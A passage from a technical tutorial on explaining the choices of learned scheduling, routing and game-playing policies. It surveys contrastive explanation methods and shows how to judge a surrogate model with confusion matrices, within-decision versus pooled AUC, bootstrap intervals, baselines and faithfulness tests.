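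Some explanations matched common sense. In Lunar Lander, the policy preferred the main engine to the left engine when the spacecraft was falling fast and rotating clockwise. The predicted effect on landing was sufficient to explain this, since the left engine would have made the rotation worse. Other explanations revealed flaws in the policy. When a cart was near the right edge of its track, the policy pushed it left to stay in bounds. When the researchers mirrored the situation, the policy still pushed left, towards the nearby edge, because its prediction about the pole's angle outweighed the danger. They concluded that the policy needed more training on that side.

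In a Tug of War game against an unfamiliar opponent, the policy had enough money to defend its bottom base but bought only one building there, and lost. The explanation for this choice was the damage the policy could do later in the top half of the map. The explanation correctly described the policy's calculation, which is all that soundness guarantees, but the calculation predicted the game badly. The policy had probably never lost to such an attack in training.

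### Completing the route that the policy did not take

An explanation can also be built by working out the foil's future directly. Kikuta, Ikeuchi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteExplainer*, do this for delivery and tourist routes. Their method goes through these steps:

1. Take a finished route and a question such as "why did the van go from B to C rather than from B to D?"
2. Keep the part of the route up to B and force the van to go to D next.
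3. Ask a conventional solver to complete the route as well as possible, with the same stops, opening times and other data.
4. Label the purpose of each leg in both routes, such as saving distance or arriving on time.
5. Compare the routes' lengths or travel times, the purposes of their remaining legs, and the share of remaining stops that each can still reach.
6. Have a language model, GPT-4, put the comparison into words.

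When a route has time limits, a rule labels the purpose of each leg by solving the rest of the problem without those limits. If the solver would still choose the same leg, the label is "distance", and otherwise it is "time". A leg that is both the shortest option and the only way to arrive on time is therefore labeled "distance".

Applying the rule requires solving many smaller problems, so Kikuta and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the labels. The table shows macro-F1 scores, out of 100, for one version that gives extra weight to rare labels in training. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the labels, so rare and common labels count equally.

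| Problem | Actual routes, 20 stops | Actual routes, 50 stops | Foil routes, 20 stops | Foil routes, 50 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limits | 94.5 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 91.9 |
| Optional stops with prizes | 89.9 | 84.4 | 88.1 | 84.4 |
| Prizes and time limits | 78.7 | 69.0 | 76.9 | 69.6 |
| Limited vehicle capacity | 91.1 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 88.6 |

The network labelled 10,000 routes in about 1 to 3 seconds, while the solvers mostly took minutes. It did almost as well on foil routes as on actual ones, which matters because a comparison needs both. The labels are much less reliable on the problem that combines prizes and time limits, though it has three possible labels instead of two. All these scores measure agreement with the rule and do not show that whatever produced the route chose a leg for the purpose on its label.

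In a demonstration, a tourist in Kyoto asks why the route goes from Fushimi Inari Shrine to Ginkaku-ji Temple rather than to Kiyomizu-dera Temple. The foil route would miss the Kyoto Geishinkan, where the tourist had to arrive between 10:30 and 11:30 for a planned guided tour and lunch. The tourist can then decide whether Kiyomizu-dera is worth missing the tour and lunch. A list of distances and opening times at Fushimi Inari would not have shown this trade-off.

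RouteExplainer works with any program that produces routes because it doesn't need to run that program. This also limits what it can explain about a learned policy. If a neural network chose C and a conventional solver completes the route through D, the comparison is between the network's later choices and the solver's. The route through D may be shorter because the solver is better at finishing routes, even if the network would have done worse by going to D. To find out how the network's choice affected its own later behaviour, an analyst would need to force the leg to D and let the network finish the route.

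### Changing the problem until the choice changes

Another way to explain a route is to change the problem until a different leg becomes the best choice. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) gives the example of a city that wants to keep traffic out of its centre. The method looks for the smallest change in tolls that would do this, which turns out to be waiving the toll on one road of the bypass. RouteExplainer would keep the tolls the same and report how much worse a detour would be. A driver would probably prefer RouteExplainer's answer, but the official who sets the tolls could use the counterfactual one.

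In *Constraint-Anchored Attribution*, Afifi (2026) explains the choices of neural networks that plan routes and schedules by altering the problem. He criticises RouteExplainer for producing unconstrained counterfactuals, which on about 81% of his routing instances would give a customer negative demand or make a time window end before it starts. If true, this would be a serious fault, because those counterfactuals would describe impossible problems.

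But his experiment does not show this about RouteExplainer, because the figure comes from a comparison method that Afifi built, which adds random numbers to a problem's data without checking the result. Only 19.3% of the altered problems passed a basic arithmetic check, and the remaining 81% or so had negative demands or reversed time windows. RouteExplainer gives the solver the original problem and fixes only the route up to and including the foil leg, so it cannot make a demand negative. Its foil routes can miss a time window, as in Kyoto, but it reports that as a consequence of the foil.

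The objection does apply to methods that alter the data at random, which Afifi's remedy is meant for. For each decision, his program tries 128 random alterations, each to one kind of data, such as demands or locations. It discards those that fail the arithmetic check and keeps the smallest one that changes the network's first choice. A constraint solver then checks whether the altered problem satisfies a formal model of feasibility. If the solver confirms this within the time limit, the program certifies the alteration.

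The certificate guarantees that the altered problem is feasible, but not that the alteration is the smallest possible, because the program tries only random alterations. The network's new choice can also be a stop other than the foil that the user named, so a foreman who asks about B might learn what would have made the dispatcher choose C.

Afifi examined 384 decisions for each of three problems:

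| Problem | Decisions with an alteration that changed the choice | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle routing with time windows | 344 | 344 |
| Orienteering (collecting prizes on a limited route) | 315 | 281 |
| Job scheduling with a choice of machines | 59 | 59 |

For vehicle routing, the constraint solver rejected nothing that had passed the arithmetic check, so the simpler check alone would have been enough. For job scheduling, the program found no usable alteration for 85% of decisions, so users would get no explanation of this kind for them.

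The same work proposes a way to identify which kind of constraint drives a decision. It multiplies the sensitivity of the network's choice to each kind of data by how much the corresponding constraint restricts the best solution. Afifi compared the result with the kind of data that had to change in the certified alterations. The two agreed in 97% of vehicle-routing cases and 77% of orienteering cases, while sensitivity alone agreed in 75% and 35%. In job scheduling, both measures agreed with the alterations every time, but the answer was always the same constraint, the choice of eligible machines, so a program that always gave that answer would also have scored 100%.

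### VisionMask

Policies that play video games or drive simulated cars often take an image as input, without a predefined list of its features. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) presented VisionMask, which learns which parts of an image support the chosen action over the others. VisionMask explains a choice by the current image rather than by the choice's consequences, but it compares actions, which most image explanations do not.

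VisionMask produces a mask for every available action, which keeps some parts of the image and replaces the rest with background. During training, it shows the masked images to the policy, whose network stays unchanged, and adjusts the masks according to the response. Let *z*(*i*, *j*) be the policy's score for action *j* when it sees the image through the mask for action *i*. For a chosen action *a*, training minimises two terms, apart from a constant factor:

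−ln[exp *z*(*a*, *a*) / Σ exp *z*(*a*, *j*)] − ln[exp *z*(*a*, *a*) / Σ exp *z*(*i*, *a*)]

The left-hand term sums over all actions *j*, and minimising it makes the policy prefer *a* to other actions when given the image with *a*'s mask applied. The right-hand term sums over all masks *i*, and minimising it makes *a*'s mask support *a* more strongly than the other masks do. Training also penalises large masks and rewards masks for which the policy, given only the discarded part of the image, has no preference among actions.

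Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods in six simulated environments. Accuracy is how often the policy takes the same action when it sees only the masked image. Insertion adds pixels from the most to the least important and measures the area under the curve of the chosen action's probability, so a higher score is better. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, so a lower score is better. Each cell gives VisionMask's score in per cent, followed by the best score among the other methods.

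| Environment | Accuracy | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 95.9 / 92.2 | 67.6 / 49.0 | 20.4 / 18.9 |
| Enduro | 98.7 / 90.3 | 41.2 / 39.1 | 32.9 / 33.3 |
| Seaquest | 99.6 / 95.3 | 34.3 / 30.0 | 6.4 / 7.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7 / 97.6 | 62.8 / 59.2 | 17.0 / 18.8 |
| VizDoom | 87.8 / 84.2 | 18.1 / 17.6 | 14.2 / 14.4 |
| Highway driving | 98.1 / 97.6 | 25.8 / 25.6 | 19.8 / 20.0 |

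VisionMask has the best score in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Its lead is large for insertion in Super Mario Bros, but an older method does nearly as well in the highway simulation. VisionMask is less consistent on other measures. In VizDoom, for instance, its masks are less concentrated on a few pixels than those of four of the other methods.

In one Super Mario Bros scene, VisionMask highlighted a dangerous plant as the reason the policy moved left. When the researchers removed the plant from the image, the policy jumped right instead. Because changing the input changed the choice, this is good evidence that the plant explains why the policy moved left rather than jumping right in that scene. The researchers also showed nine masked scenes to 63 people. Over 89% said the masks helped them understand the policy's decisions, but their answers do not show whether they understood the decisions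 better.

The scores measure the quality of the mask for the chosen action. A user who asks about a particular foil would also want to see what supported that foil, but its mask may be empty because Zuo and colleagues deliberately allow empty masks for actions the policy did not choose. The scores therefore provide little evidence of how well VisionMask answers questions about a particular foil.

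### What each method needs

A company that has only decision records can't use most of these methods, but it can still learn something about action values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, under a standard model of noisy choice, a policy that plans ahead has the same choice probabilities as one that compares current scores, if those scores are the planning policy's action values. The log-odds from a pairwise classifier can therefore estimate the difference between two actions' values, even when the policy plans far ahead. If the policy always takes the highest-scoring action, the records show which value was higher but not by how much.

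The total scores of two choices do not show what makes up the difference between them. According to *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026), which studies what AI agents learn from the software they act through, different rewards can lead to the same optimal policy, and so can different rules for how situations change. For example, one dispatcher's 3-point lead for A over B might combine +6 for lateness, +2 for wear and −5 for energy. Another dispatcher, trained on other rewards, might have the same lead from +4 for wear and −1 for lateness. If their totals matched in every situation, the two dispatchers would make the same choices, and no classifier could distinguish them using only those choices.

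The table lists what an analyst needs for each method.

| Method | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Pairwise classifier | Decision records with features and rejected candidates |
| Reward decomposition, as Juozapaitis and colleagues use it | Separate reward components and a policy trained on them, which usually means retraining |
| Prediction by time step | Records of what followed each action, including foils, and the ability to ask the policy what it would do next |
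| Embedded self-prediction | Useful features of the future and a new policy built around them |
| RouteExplainer | The complete routing problem, a solver and labelled routes, but no access to the policy |
| Constraint-Anchored Attribution | The ability to run the policy on altered problems, a model of feasibility and, to identify constraints, the policy's internal gradients |
| VisionMask | The policy's network during training, then only the image and the action |

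A company that expects questions about consequences can prepare by logging each reward component separately. This requires no change to the policy, since the reward function usually calculates the components before adding them. If the logs also include what happened after each action, and the company can still run the policy, an analyst could later estimate the component values without retraining the policy.

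## Testing discrimination with confusion matrices and ROC curves

Any of these models can give the foreman a clear answer and still predict the dispatcher's choices poorly. An analyst should therefore use decisions left out of training to test the model's discrimination, which is how well its scores separate chosen candidates from rejected ones.

A score becomes a prediction once the analyst sets a threshold and counts every candidate that reaches it as "predicted chosen". A confusion matrix then sorts the candidates into four cells:

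| | Predicted chosen | Predicted rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Actually chosen | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Actually rejected | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

The true-positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of chosen candidates that the model correctly predicts as chosen, TP/(TP + FN). The false-positive rate is the share of rejected candidates that it wrongly predicts as chosen, FP/(FP + TN). As the threshold is lowered, both rates rise or stay the same. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under it.

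*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) works through an example from radiology. One reader rated 109 brain scans from 1, definitely normal, to 5, definitely abnormal. If only a 5 counts as a positive, the reader caught 33 of the 51 abnormal scans (65%) and wrongly flagged 2 of the 58 normal ones (3%). If a 4 counts too, the rates rise to 86% and 22%. Plotting the two rates for every threshold and joining the points with straight lines gives an ROC curve with an area of 0.893 under it.

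That area is also a probability. It is the chance that a random abnormal scan gets a higher rating than a random normal one, with ties counted as half:

AUC = P(*s*⁺ > *s*⁻) + ½ P(*s*⁺ = *s*⁻)

Here *s*⁺ is the score of a random positive and *s*⁻ is the score of a random negative. The 109 scans make 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs of one abnormal and one normal scan. The reader ranked the equivalent of 2,642 pairs correctly, which again gives 0.893. Hanley and McNeil connect this pairwise ranking to an older experiment in which an observer sees two stimuli and must say which contains the signal. The AUC is the observer's expected share of correct answers.

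A contrastive question has nearly the same form as the comparisons used to compute AUC, since the foreman names two jobs and the model should identify which one ran. But the foreman's two jobs were waiting in the same queue, while an ordinary AUC pairs candidates from anywhere in the log.

### Scoring one candidate at a time

Suppose an analyst tests a classifier on 1,000 decisions with 10 candidates each. The classifier has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, which seem good.

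| | Predicted chosen | Predicted rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Actually chosen | 800 | 200 |
| Actually rejected | 900 | 8,100 |

The classifier's accuracy is 89%, slightly below the 90% that a program would get by labeling every candidate "rejected", since nine in ten candidates are rejected. Its precision, the share of its "chosen" predictions that are correct, is only 800/1,700, or 47%.

Longer queues make this worse. With 100 candidates per decision and the same two rates, there would be 9,900 false positives and precision would fall to 7%, yet the point on the ROC curve would not move. A precision–recall curve shows the drop because it plots precision against recall (another name for the true-positive rate) over all thresholds. Guessing gives a precision equal to the base rate, the share of candidates that are actually chosen, so the baseline for comparison is 10% with ten candidates and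 1% with a hundred.

When one outcome is rare, reporting only one kind of error can reverse the conclusion. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) compared a learned classifier with sets of simple rules on access requests, of which 2.0% deserved a permit. One rule set refused everybody. Its rate of wrongful refusals was 97 percentage points higher than the classifier's, and its rate of wrongful permits was 20 points lower, so which one looks better depends on which error is reported. Accuracy would also mislead, because it favors the rule set even though that rule set never grants a deserved permit. At a base rate of 2%, these differences imply an accuracy of about 98% for refusing everybody and about 80% for the classifier.

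Applying a threshold to each candidate separately also doesn't account for the dispatcher running exactly one job. In the matrix above, the classifier predicts an average of 1.7 chosen jobs per decision. Top-choice agreement, which Duan and colleagues used to test their program bank, avoids this problem by measuring how often the policy took the candidate with the highest score.

Agreement and AUC can differ widely. Suppose the chosen candidate outscores 90% of its nine rivals on average, so that in 1,000 decisions it loses 900 of 9,000 comparisons. The model's top choice is right only 10% of the time if those losses fall in 900 different decisions, but 90% of the time if they all fall in the same 100. Agreement matters more for the question "why A?", and the pairwise comparisons matter more for "why A rather than B?", because a model can rank A above B correctly while wrongly putting C at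 the top.

### Scoring pairs

Test pairs, like training pairs, need to list the chosen and rejected jobs in random order or in both orders. If the chosen job always comes first, a model that always answers "first" is always right. No pair is then labelled "second", so the false-positive rate is zero divided by zero and the ROC curve can't be drawn.

Suppose the analyst includes both orders of 1,000 pairs, and the classifier's log-odds change sign when the jobs swap places. If it gets 810 pairs right, the matrix has to be:

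| | Predicts the first job | Predicts the second job |
|---|---|---|
| First job ran | 810 | 190 |
| Second job ran | 190 | 810 |

All four cells follow from the number 810. Accuracy, precision and the true-positive rate are all 81%, and the false-positive rate is 19%, so reporting all four adds no evidence. Accuracy is easy to interpret because the base rate is 50% by design. The rows can differ for a classifier that does not reverse, such as the three-question tree. If it were right 85% of the time when the first job ran and 70% when the second did, the analyst would know that it was reacting to the order.

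The ROC curve for these rows contains more than the matrix, but it answers a slightly different question. For the dispatcher's choice of A, the linear classifier gave log-odds of +2 over B and −0.25 over C:

| Row | Log-odds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A − B | +2 | 1 |
| B − A | −2 | 0 |
| A − C | −0.25 | 1 |
| C − A | +0.25 | 0 |

With a threshold of zero, the classifier gets A against B right and A against C wrong, so its accuracy is 0.5. The AUC is the fraction of pairs in which a row labelled 1 scores higher than a row labelled 0. The score of +2 is higher than both −2 and +0.25, while −0.25 is higher than only −2, so the AUC is three out of four, or 0.75.

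If *d* is the log-odds in favour of the job that actually ran, the AUC over both orders is the chance that *d*ᵢ + *d*ⱼ is above zero for two pairs drawn at random, with half credit for exactly zero. A confident correct prediction can therefore make up for a narrow miss, and a confident miss can outweigh a narrowly correct prediction. For example, log-odds of −2, +0.25 and +0.25 give an accuracy of 0.67 but an AUC of only 0.44. The AUC is useful for judging whether large log-odds deserve more trust than small ones, but analysts should report pair accuracy to show how often the classifier agrees with the dispatcher.

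Published work uses several of these designs. Movva and colleagues reported AUCs for pairs in random order. Gombolay and colleagues trained on both orders, but their published rates describe moments in a schedule rather than pairs. Their simulated expert assigned 20 tasks to two workers. A decision tree identified both the right task and when to start it 95% of the time, and it correctly predicted that no task should start 96% of the time. These rates are a sensitivity and a specificity (one minus the false-positive rate), but the negatives are idle moments, not rejected tasks. The rates therefore reflect the combined performance of the classifier that ranks tasks and the one that decides whether to act.

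Gombolay and colleagues found that training on pairs of tasks worked better than judging each task alone or putting the features of all 20 tasks in one long row. After they tuned the tree's leaf size, five error-free schedules were enough for both rates to average at least 90%. With five schedules from an expert who erred 20% of the time, tuning raised the sensitivity from 59% to 82%. However, the expert switched between three fixed rules depending on the problem, which a tree is well suited to imitate.

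### Comparing jobs that never competed

An analyst who puts the scores of all candidates from all decisions into one list gets a pooled AUC. It can be too low. Suppose the classifier gives these scores in two decisions:

| Decision | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.7 |
| Tuesday | 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2 |

The chosen job scores highest on both days, so the within-decision AUC is 1.0. But Tuesday's chosen job scores below Monday's rejected jobs, which reduces the pooled AUC to 0.75. This is not an error for a contrastive explanation, because the dispatcher did not have to choose between Monday's jobs and Tuesday's. In the conditional logit, adding 5 to every score in one queue leaves every probability in that queue unchanged, but it can greatly change the pooled AUC.

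The pooled AUC can also be too high. Suppose a program uses only the number of waiting jobs, *m*, and gives each job a score of 1/*m*. With one queue of 2 jobs and another of 10, the scores within each queue are equal, so the within-decision AUC is 0.5. The pooled AUC is 0.70, because a job in the short queue has a higher score and was also more likely to be chosen.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, write the relation between the two as

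AUC(pooled) = *w* · AUC(within) + (1 − *w*) · AUC(across)

where *w* is the share of all positive–negative pairs that come from the same group. If each group is a decision with one chosen candidate, their formula for *w* simplifies to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of decisions, however long the queues are. In both examples *n* is 2, so half of the comparisons are within decisions. In a log of 1,000 decisions, only one comparison in a thousand is, and the other 999 are between jobs that never competed.

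Their own subject is the prediction of whether an AI agent will fail at a programming task. Such a prediction could save money by stopping a hopeless run early, but only if it can tell a failing run from a successful run at the same task. In one illustration, an agent attempted two tasks ten times each, solving one of them nine times and the other once. A program that gives every run its task's failure rate gets a pooled AUC of 0.90 without looking at any run, and exactly 0.5 within each task. The same thing happened across 80,036 recorded runs:

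| What the predictor used | Pooled AUC | Within-task AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The run's opening 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| The run's opening 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Only the failure rate for that task and AI model | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The predictor with the highest pooled AUC uses no information about the run itself. In a fixed-budget simulation, stopping runs early helped only when the within-task AUC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, well above what any of the early predictors achieved.

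*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found a similar gap for a measure of how certain a language model is of its answers. The measure ranked correct answers above incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.801 for answers to different questions, but only 0.583 for answers to the same question. About 99% of the pairs were from different questions, so the pooled AUC was 0.799. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) expresses such a drop as a share of the pooled AUC's gain over chance. Calculated this way, the drop from 0.799 to 0.583 is 72% of the certainty measure's gain over chance.

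Pooling does not always inflate a score this much. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), a method for estimating an AI system's confidence still had an average AUC of 0.79 when the researchers compared only attempts at questions of equal difficulty. They measured difficulty by how many of three other models had solved the question. This gives only four levels, so questions at the same level probably still differed somewhat in difficulty. An analyst can't know in advance how much pooling will inflate a score, and so has to calculate it both with and without pooling.

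*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that if a dataset contains only one attempt at each problem, none of the pairs come from the same problem, so a pooled AUC cannot measure differences between attempts at the same problem. A dispatcher's log has the same defect if it lists the jobs that ran and, separately, a sample of jobs that were waiting at other times. A classifier might separate the two lists almost perfectly by detecting which weeks were busy.

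Comparisons across groups are sometimes relevant. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (Sudjianto and Liu, 2025) splits the pooled AUC into a grid, where each cell compares one group's positives with the negatives of the same or another group. In the paper's six-item example, the overall AUC is 0.889, but the AUC within one of the two groups is 0.5. The intended application is lending, where a bank may rank applicants from all groups against each other, so a poor score in any cell is a problem. For single decisions, only the cells that compare a group with itself matter. A grid could still help an analyst who groups decisions by shift or policy version, as long as each comparison stays inside one queue.

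### Averages that share a name

Within-decision AUC is an average that can be weighted in several ways. Suppose the chosen job outscores its one rival in a queue of 2 and scores below all 100 rivals in a queue of 101. Weighting the decisions equally gives 0.5, and weighting the pairs equally gives 0.01. Equal weight for decisions suits a foreman who asks about one decision at a time. If a classifier scores candidates separately, it favours A over B exactly when A has the higher score, so this decision-weighted AUC equals pair accuracy with each pair from a queue of *m* jobs weighted by 1/(*m* − 1).

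Recommender systems have the same problem with users in place of decisions. *SAILRec* (2026) gives each user equal weight, while *MMBee* (2024) reports both an equal average and one weighted by how many items each user saw. Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev (2021), in *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems*, fed identical film recommendations to several software libraries and got very different values for the AUC:

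| Calculation | Value |
|---|---|
| All users pooled | 0.687 |
| Equal average over users | 0.705 |
| Average weighted by each user's number of rated items, skipping some users | 0.858 |
| Average using only each user's top 20 recommendations | 0.283 |

Some of the libraries used "AUC" for the pooled version, and others used it for the average over users. Of 15 papers Tamm and colleagues examined, 7 did not make clear how their measures were calculated. A report on the dispatcher should therefore give the formula, weights and treatment of ties.

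The analyst should also report how groups with no defined AUC were handled. The AUC is undefined when a queue has only one job, so no candidate is rejected, or when the decision is to run nothing, so none is chosen. The histopathology researchers left out any group whose cases all belonged to one class, which is reasonable if the analyst also reports how many decisions this removes. Some of the libraries that Tamm and colleagues tested entered a zero instead, which lowers the average for reasons unrelated to the model.

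### Thresholds and abstention

A classifier that compares two jobs has a natural threshold at log-odds of zero, so an analyst doesn't need to choose one to find out which job it favours. Choosing a threshold is useful for deciding when to withhold an explanation.

The program that writes explanations can compare the surrogate's prediction with the job the dispatcher ran and abstain when they differ, as they did for the linear classifier on A against C. But the remaining explanations then agree with the dispatcher by construction, so their accuracy is meaningless. Even random guessing would reach 100%. Coverage, the share of questions that get an answer, is the informative number. Guessing would cover 50% of pairs, or 10% of decisions with ten candidates if the surrogate has to rank the winner first.

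Accuracy keeps its meaning if the program decides whether it is confident before it looks at the dispatcher's choice. The 1,000 invented pairs from the matrix above might divide like this:

| Size of the log-odds, ignoring the sign | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | 600 | 570 (95%) |
| 1 or less | 400 | 240 (60%) |

The program could explain the 570 pairs and decline the 400 uncertain ones, for a coverage of 57%. It would send the 30 confident misses to the analyst, because they are the most likely to reveal a missing feature, such as a shared setup. The cut-off of 1 needs to be chosen using decisions that aren't in the table, or the analyst could pick whichever value happens to look best. For example, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used half of their tasks to choose thresholds for stopping runs and the other half to measure the results.

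Abstention can also be part of the model. *Policy Trees for Prediction* (2024) describes a decision tree that, for each case, either picks one of several predictive models or rejects the case. Rejection has a fixed value, for instance that of a model that always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7. The tree learns to reject the kinds of case in which the real models tend to do worse. For the dispatcher, such a tree might contain a rule like "no explanations when more than three machines are idle", so a foreman could see in advance where the surrogate is weak.

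### Near and distant foils

Distant foils are easy to beat, and most queues contain many of them. In another invented test, each of 1,000 decisions has two near foils and seven distant ones:

| Foils | Pairs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% |
| Distant | 7,000 | 6,860 | 98% |
| All | 9,000 | 8,060 | 90% |

The surrogate is right on 60% of comparisons with jobs that nearly ran, so the headline figure of 90% is misleading if foremen mostly ask about those jobs. The analyst should make a separate confusion matrix for each kind of foil, even though each matrix reduces to one number when both orders of every comparison are included.

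The analyst also has to define "near" without using the surrogate's scores. If near foils were those the surrogate scores close to the winner, it would seem to discriminate poorly on them regardless of what the policy chose, because its scores barely separate them from the winner. The policy's scores are a better measure of nearness if the log contains them, and feature similarity is another option.

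*ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives a real example of this effect from geology, in which the score for a place on a map is its distance to the nearest fault. The AUC was 0.89 over the whole map, 0.79 within 20 km of a fault, 0.71 within 10 km and 0.66 within 5 km. Restricting the area removed the easy comparisons with remote places but did not change the score itself. An AUC for the dispatcher likewise depends on which jobs were waiting, so figures from a quiet month and a busy one are not directly comparable.

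### How certain the figures are

Hanley and McNeil give a standard error of 0.032 for the AUC of 0.893. Their formula accounts for each scan being used in many comparisons, but it assumes that the scans are independent. Jobs in the same queue are not independent, because the policy chooses exactly one of them.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues provide a formula for how far a within-group AUC strays from 0.5 by chance when the scores are worthless. For *n* decisions with *m* candidates each, no ties and one winner per decision, it becomes

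σ = √[(*m* + 1) / (12*n*(*m* − 1))]

The table shows the result for 1,000 decisions, next to the value an analyst would get by wrongly treating every pair as a separate observation.

| Candidates per decision | Pairs | σ | σ if the pairs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 9,000 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 99,000 | 0.009 | 0.002 |

Increasing the number of candidates per decision from 10 to 100 adds 90,000 pairs but hardly any certainty, because there are still only 1,000 choices. The formula is also useful for planning a test. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculate that a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect if the true AUC is at least 0.5 + 2.80σ. With ten candidates per decision, this minimum is 0.53 for a log of 1,000 decisions and 0.59 for a log of 100.

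The bootstrap is the usual way to estimate the uncertainty of an AUC well above chance. The analyst draws 1,000 decisions at random from the log, with replacement, keeping all the candidates of each decision together, and recalculates the AUC. After repeating this a few thousand times, the analyst reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Drawing single pairs instead of whole decisions, or treating both orders of a pair as separate observations, would make the range too narrow.

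Whole decisions may still be too small a unit, because the classifier can repeat the same mistake about a job in every queue where that job waits. Drawing whole days keeps these repeated mistakes together, but a two-week log then contains only 14 units, and the range becomes unreliable. *Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data* (2026) checks a method for making such ranges by simulating populations with a known AUC, repeatedly drawing samples in clusters, and counting how often the range contains the true value. A 95% range should contain it about 95% of the time. An analyst with a dispatcher simulator could run the same check on simulated days.

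To compare two classifiers, the analyst should calculate both AUCs on each bootstrap sample and look at the range of the difference. The ranges of the individual AUCs can overlap even when one classifier is consistently better, because a sample with harder decisions lowers both scores.

### Baselines and ceilings

An AUC of 0.86 means little without a much simpler model for comparison. For the dispatcher, the obvious baseline ranks the jobs by slack alone. If that baseline gets a within-decision AUC of 0.84, the explanations' claims about work and setup are supported by a gain of only 0.02, and the analyst should check whether the bootstrap range for that gain includes zero. The decision tree in Duan and colleagues' TSP test, for example, did little better than the nearest-city rule. Beating the baseline shows only that a feature helps to predict the choice, not that it moved the policy.

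A different baseline gives every candidate in a queue the same score, based on the situation alone. Its within-decision AUC is 0.5, so any pooled AUC above 0.5 comes from differences between decisions. These differences can have a large effect. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) used each AI system's ability and each task's estimated difficulty to predict whether the system would solve the task. Assuming that every task was equally difficult still gave an AUC of 0.715, because the systems differed in ability. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, although this could not rank any two tasks in the same benchmark. The paper reported an accuracy of zero on such pairs because it counted ties as wrong, but with half credit for ties the accuracy would have been 0.5.

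The analyst can test the whole procedure, including the training, by shuffling the choices. Within each decision, the analyst labels a random candidate as the chosen one, then trains and tests the classifier again. Over many repetitions, the within-decision AUC should average 0.5. If it doesn't, information about the label is leaking into the features, perhaps because the software always lists the chosen candidate first. The pooled AUC can stay above 0.5 even when the choices are shuffled. In the example with queues of 2 and 10, it stays at 0.70, so a pooled AUC there would have to exceed 0.70 rather than 0.5.

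A policy that chooses partly at random limits how high every measure can go. In the dispatcher's trace, A had a probability of 0.5, C of 0.4 and B of 0.1. Suppose a surrogate reproduces these probabilities exactly and ranks the jobs in that order. When A runs, it ranks above both rivals. When C runs, it ranks above only B, and when B runs, it ranks above neither. The expected within-decision AUC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.70, and the top choice is right only half the time. On such decisions, an AUC of 0.69 would be close to the best possible. An analyst whose log contains the probabilities can calculate this maximum for every decision and report it next to the AUC.

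## Whether the explanation names what moved the policy

A surrogate can reach the highest possible AUC and still give the wrong reasons for a policy's choices. Suppose the dispatcher reads slack but not a job's priority code, which the order system works out as 10 minus the hours of slack. Job A then has a code of 8, job B has 5 and job C has 7. One analyst trains a classifier on slack, work and setup, while another uses the code in place of slack. For A over B, they get:

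| Classifier | Weight | A minus B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| With slack | −0.5 per hour | −3 hours | +1.5 |
| With the code | +0.5 per point | +3 points | +1.5 |

The two classifiers give every pair of jobs the same log-odds, so their confusion matrices, ROC curves and AUCs are identical on any log in which the code follows the formula. One classifier leads to the explanation that A had less slack, and the other that A had a higher priority. The second explanation is false because the dispatcher never reads the code. The code is a proxy, a feature that predicts the choice only because it varies with something the policy does read.

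An explanation is faithful if it names what in fact moved the policy's choice. More records of the same kind would not help the analysts decide which explanation is faithful, but anyone who can run the dispatcher can change one feature of one job and ask again. These invented results start from the probabilities in the sample trace:

| Edit to job B | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
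| Slack from 5 hours to 1, code left at 5 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Code from 5 to 9, slack left at 5 hours | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Editing slack makes B the most likely job, while editing the code has no effect. The slack edit raises B's log-odds against A from −1.6 to +0.4, or 0.5 per hour of slack, which matches the first classifier's estimate.

### When a proxy is good enough

For some purposes, an explanation that gives the wrong reason does no harm. A worker who fetches materials wants to know which job will run next, and can predict that as well from the code as from slack. One could argue that faithfulness is then unnecessary, since both explanations fit every choice the dispatcher makes.

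This argument works only while the code stays correlated with slack. Suppose the sales department starts giving its largest customers a code of 9 regardless of their deadlines. The classifier that uses slack will predict as well as before, but the one that uses the code will start to fail, even though the dispatcher has not changed. A test on last year's log would not reveal this.

People who act on an explanation can also break the link between priority code and slack. If the foreman hears that A had a higher priority, he may ask the sales department to raise B's code. B's slack stays at 5 hours, and B keeps waiting. The two classifiers make the same predictions for every job in the log, but their predictions differ when somebody changes a job, and the foreman needs to know what such a change would do. The classifier that uses the code would also wrongly suggest to an inspector that the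 dispatcher favours certain customers.

### Models with known rules

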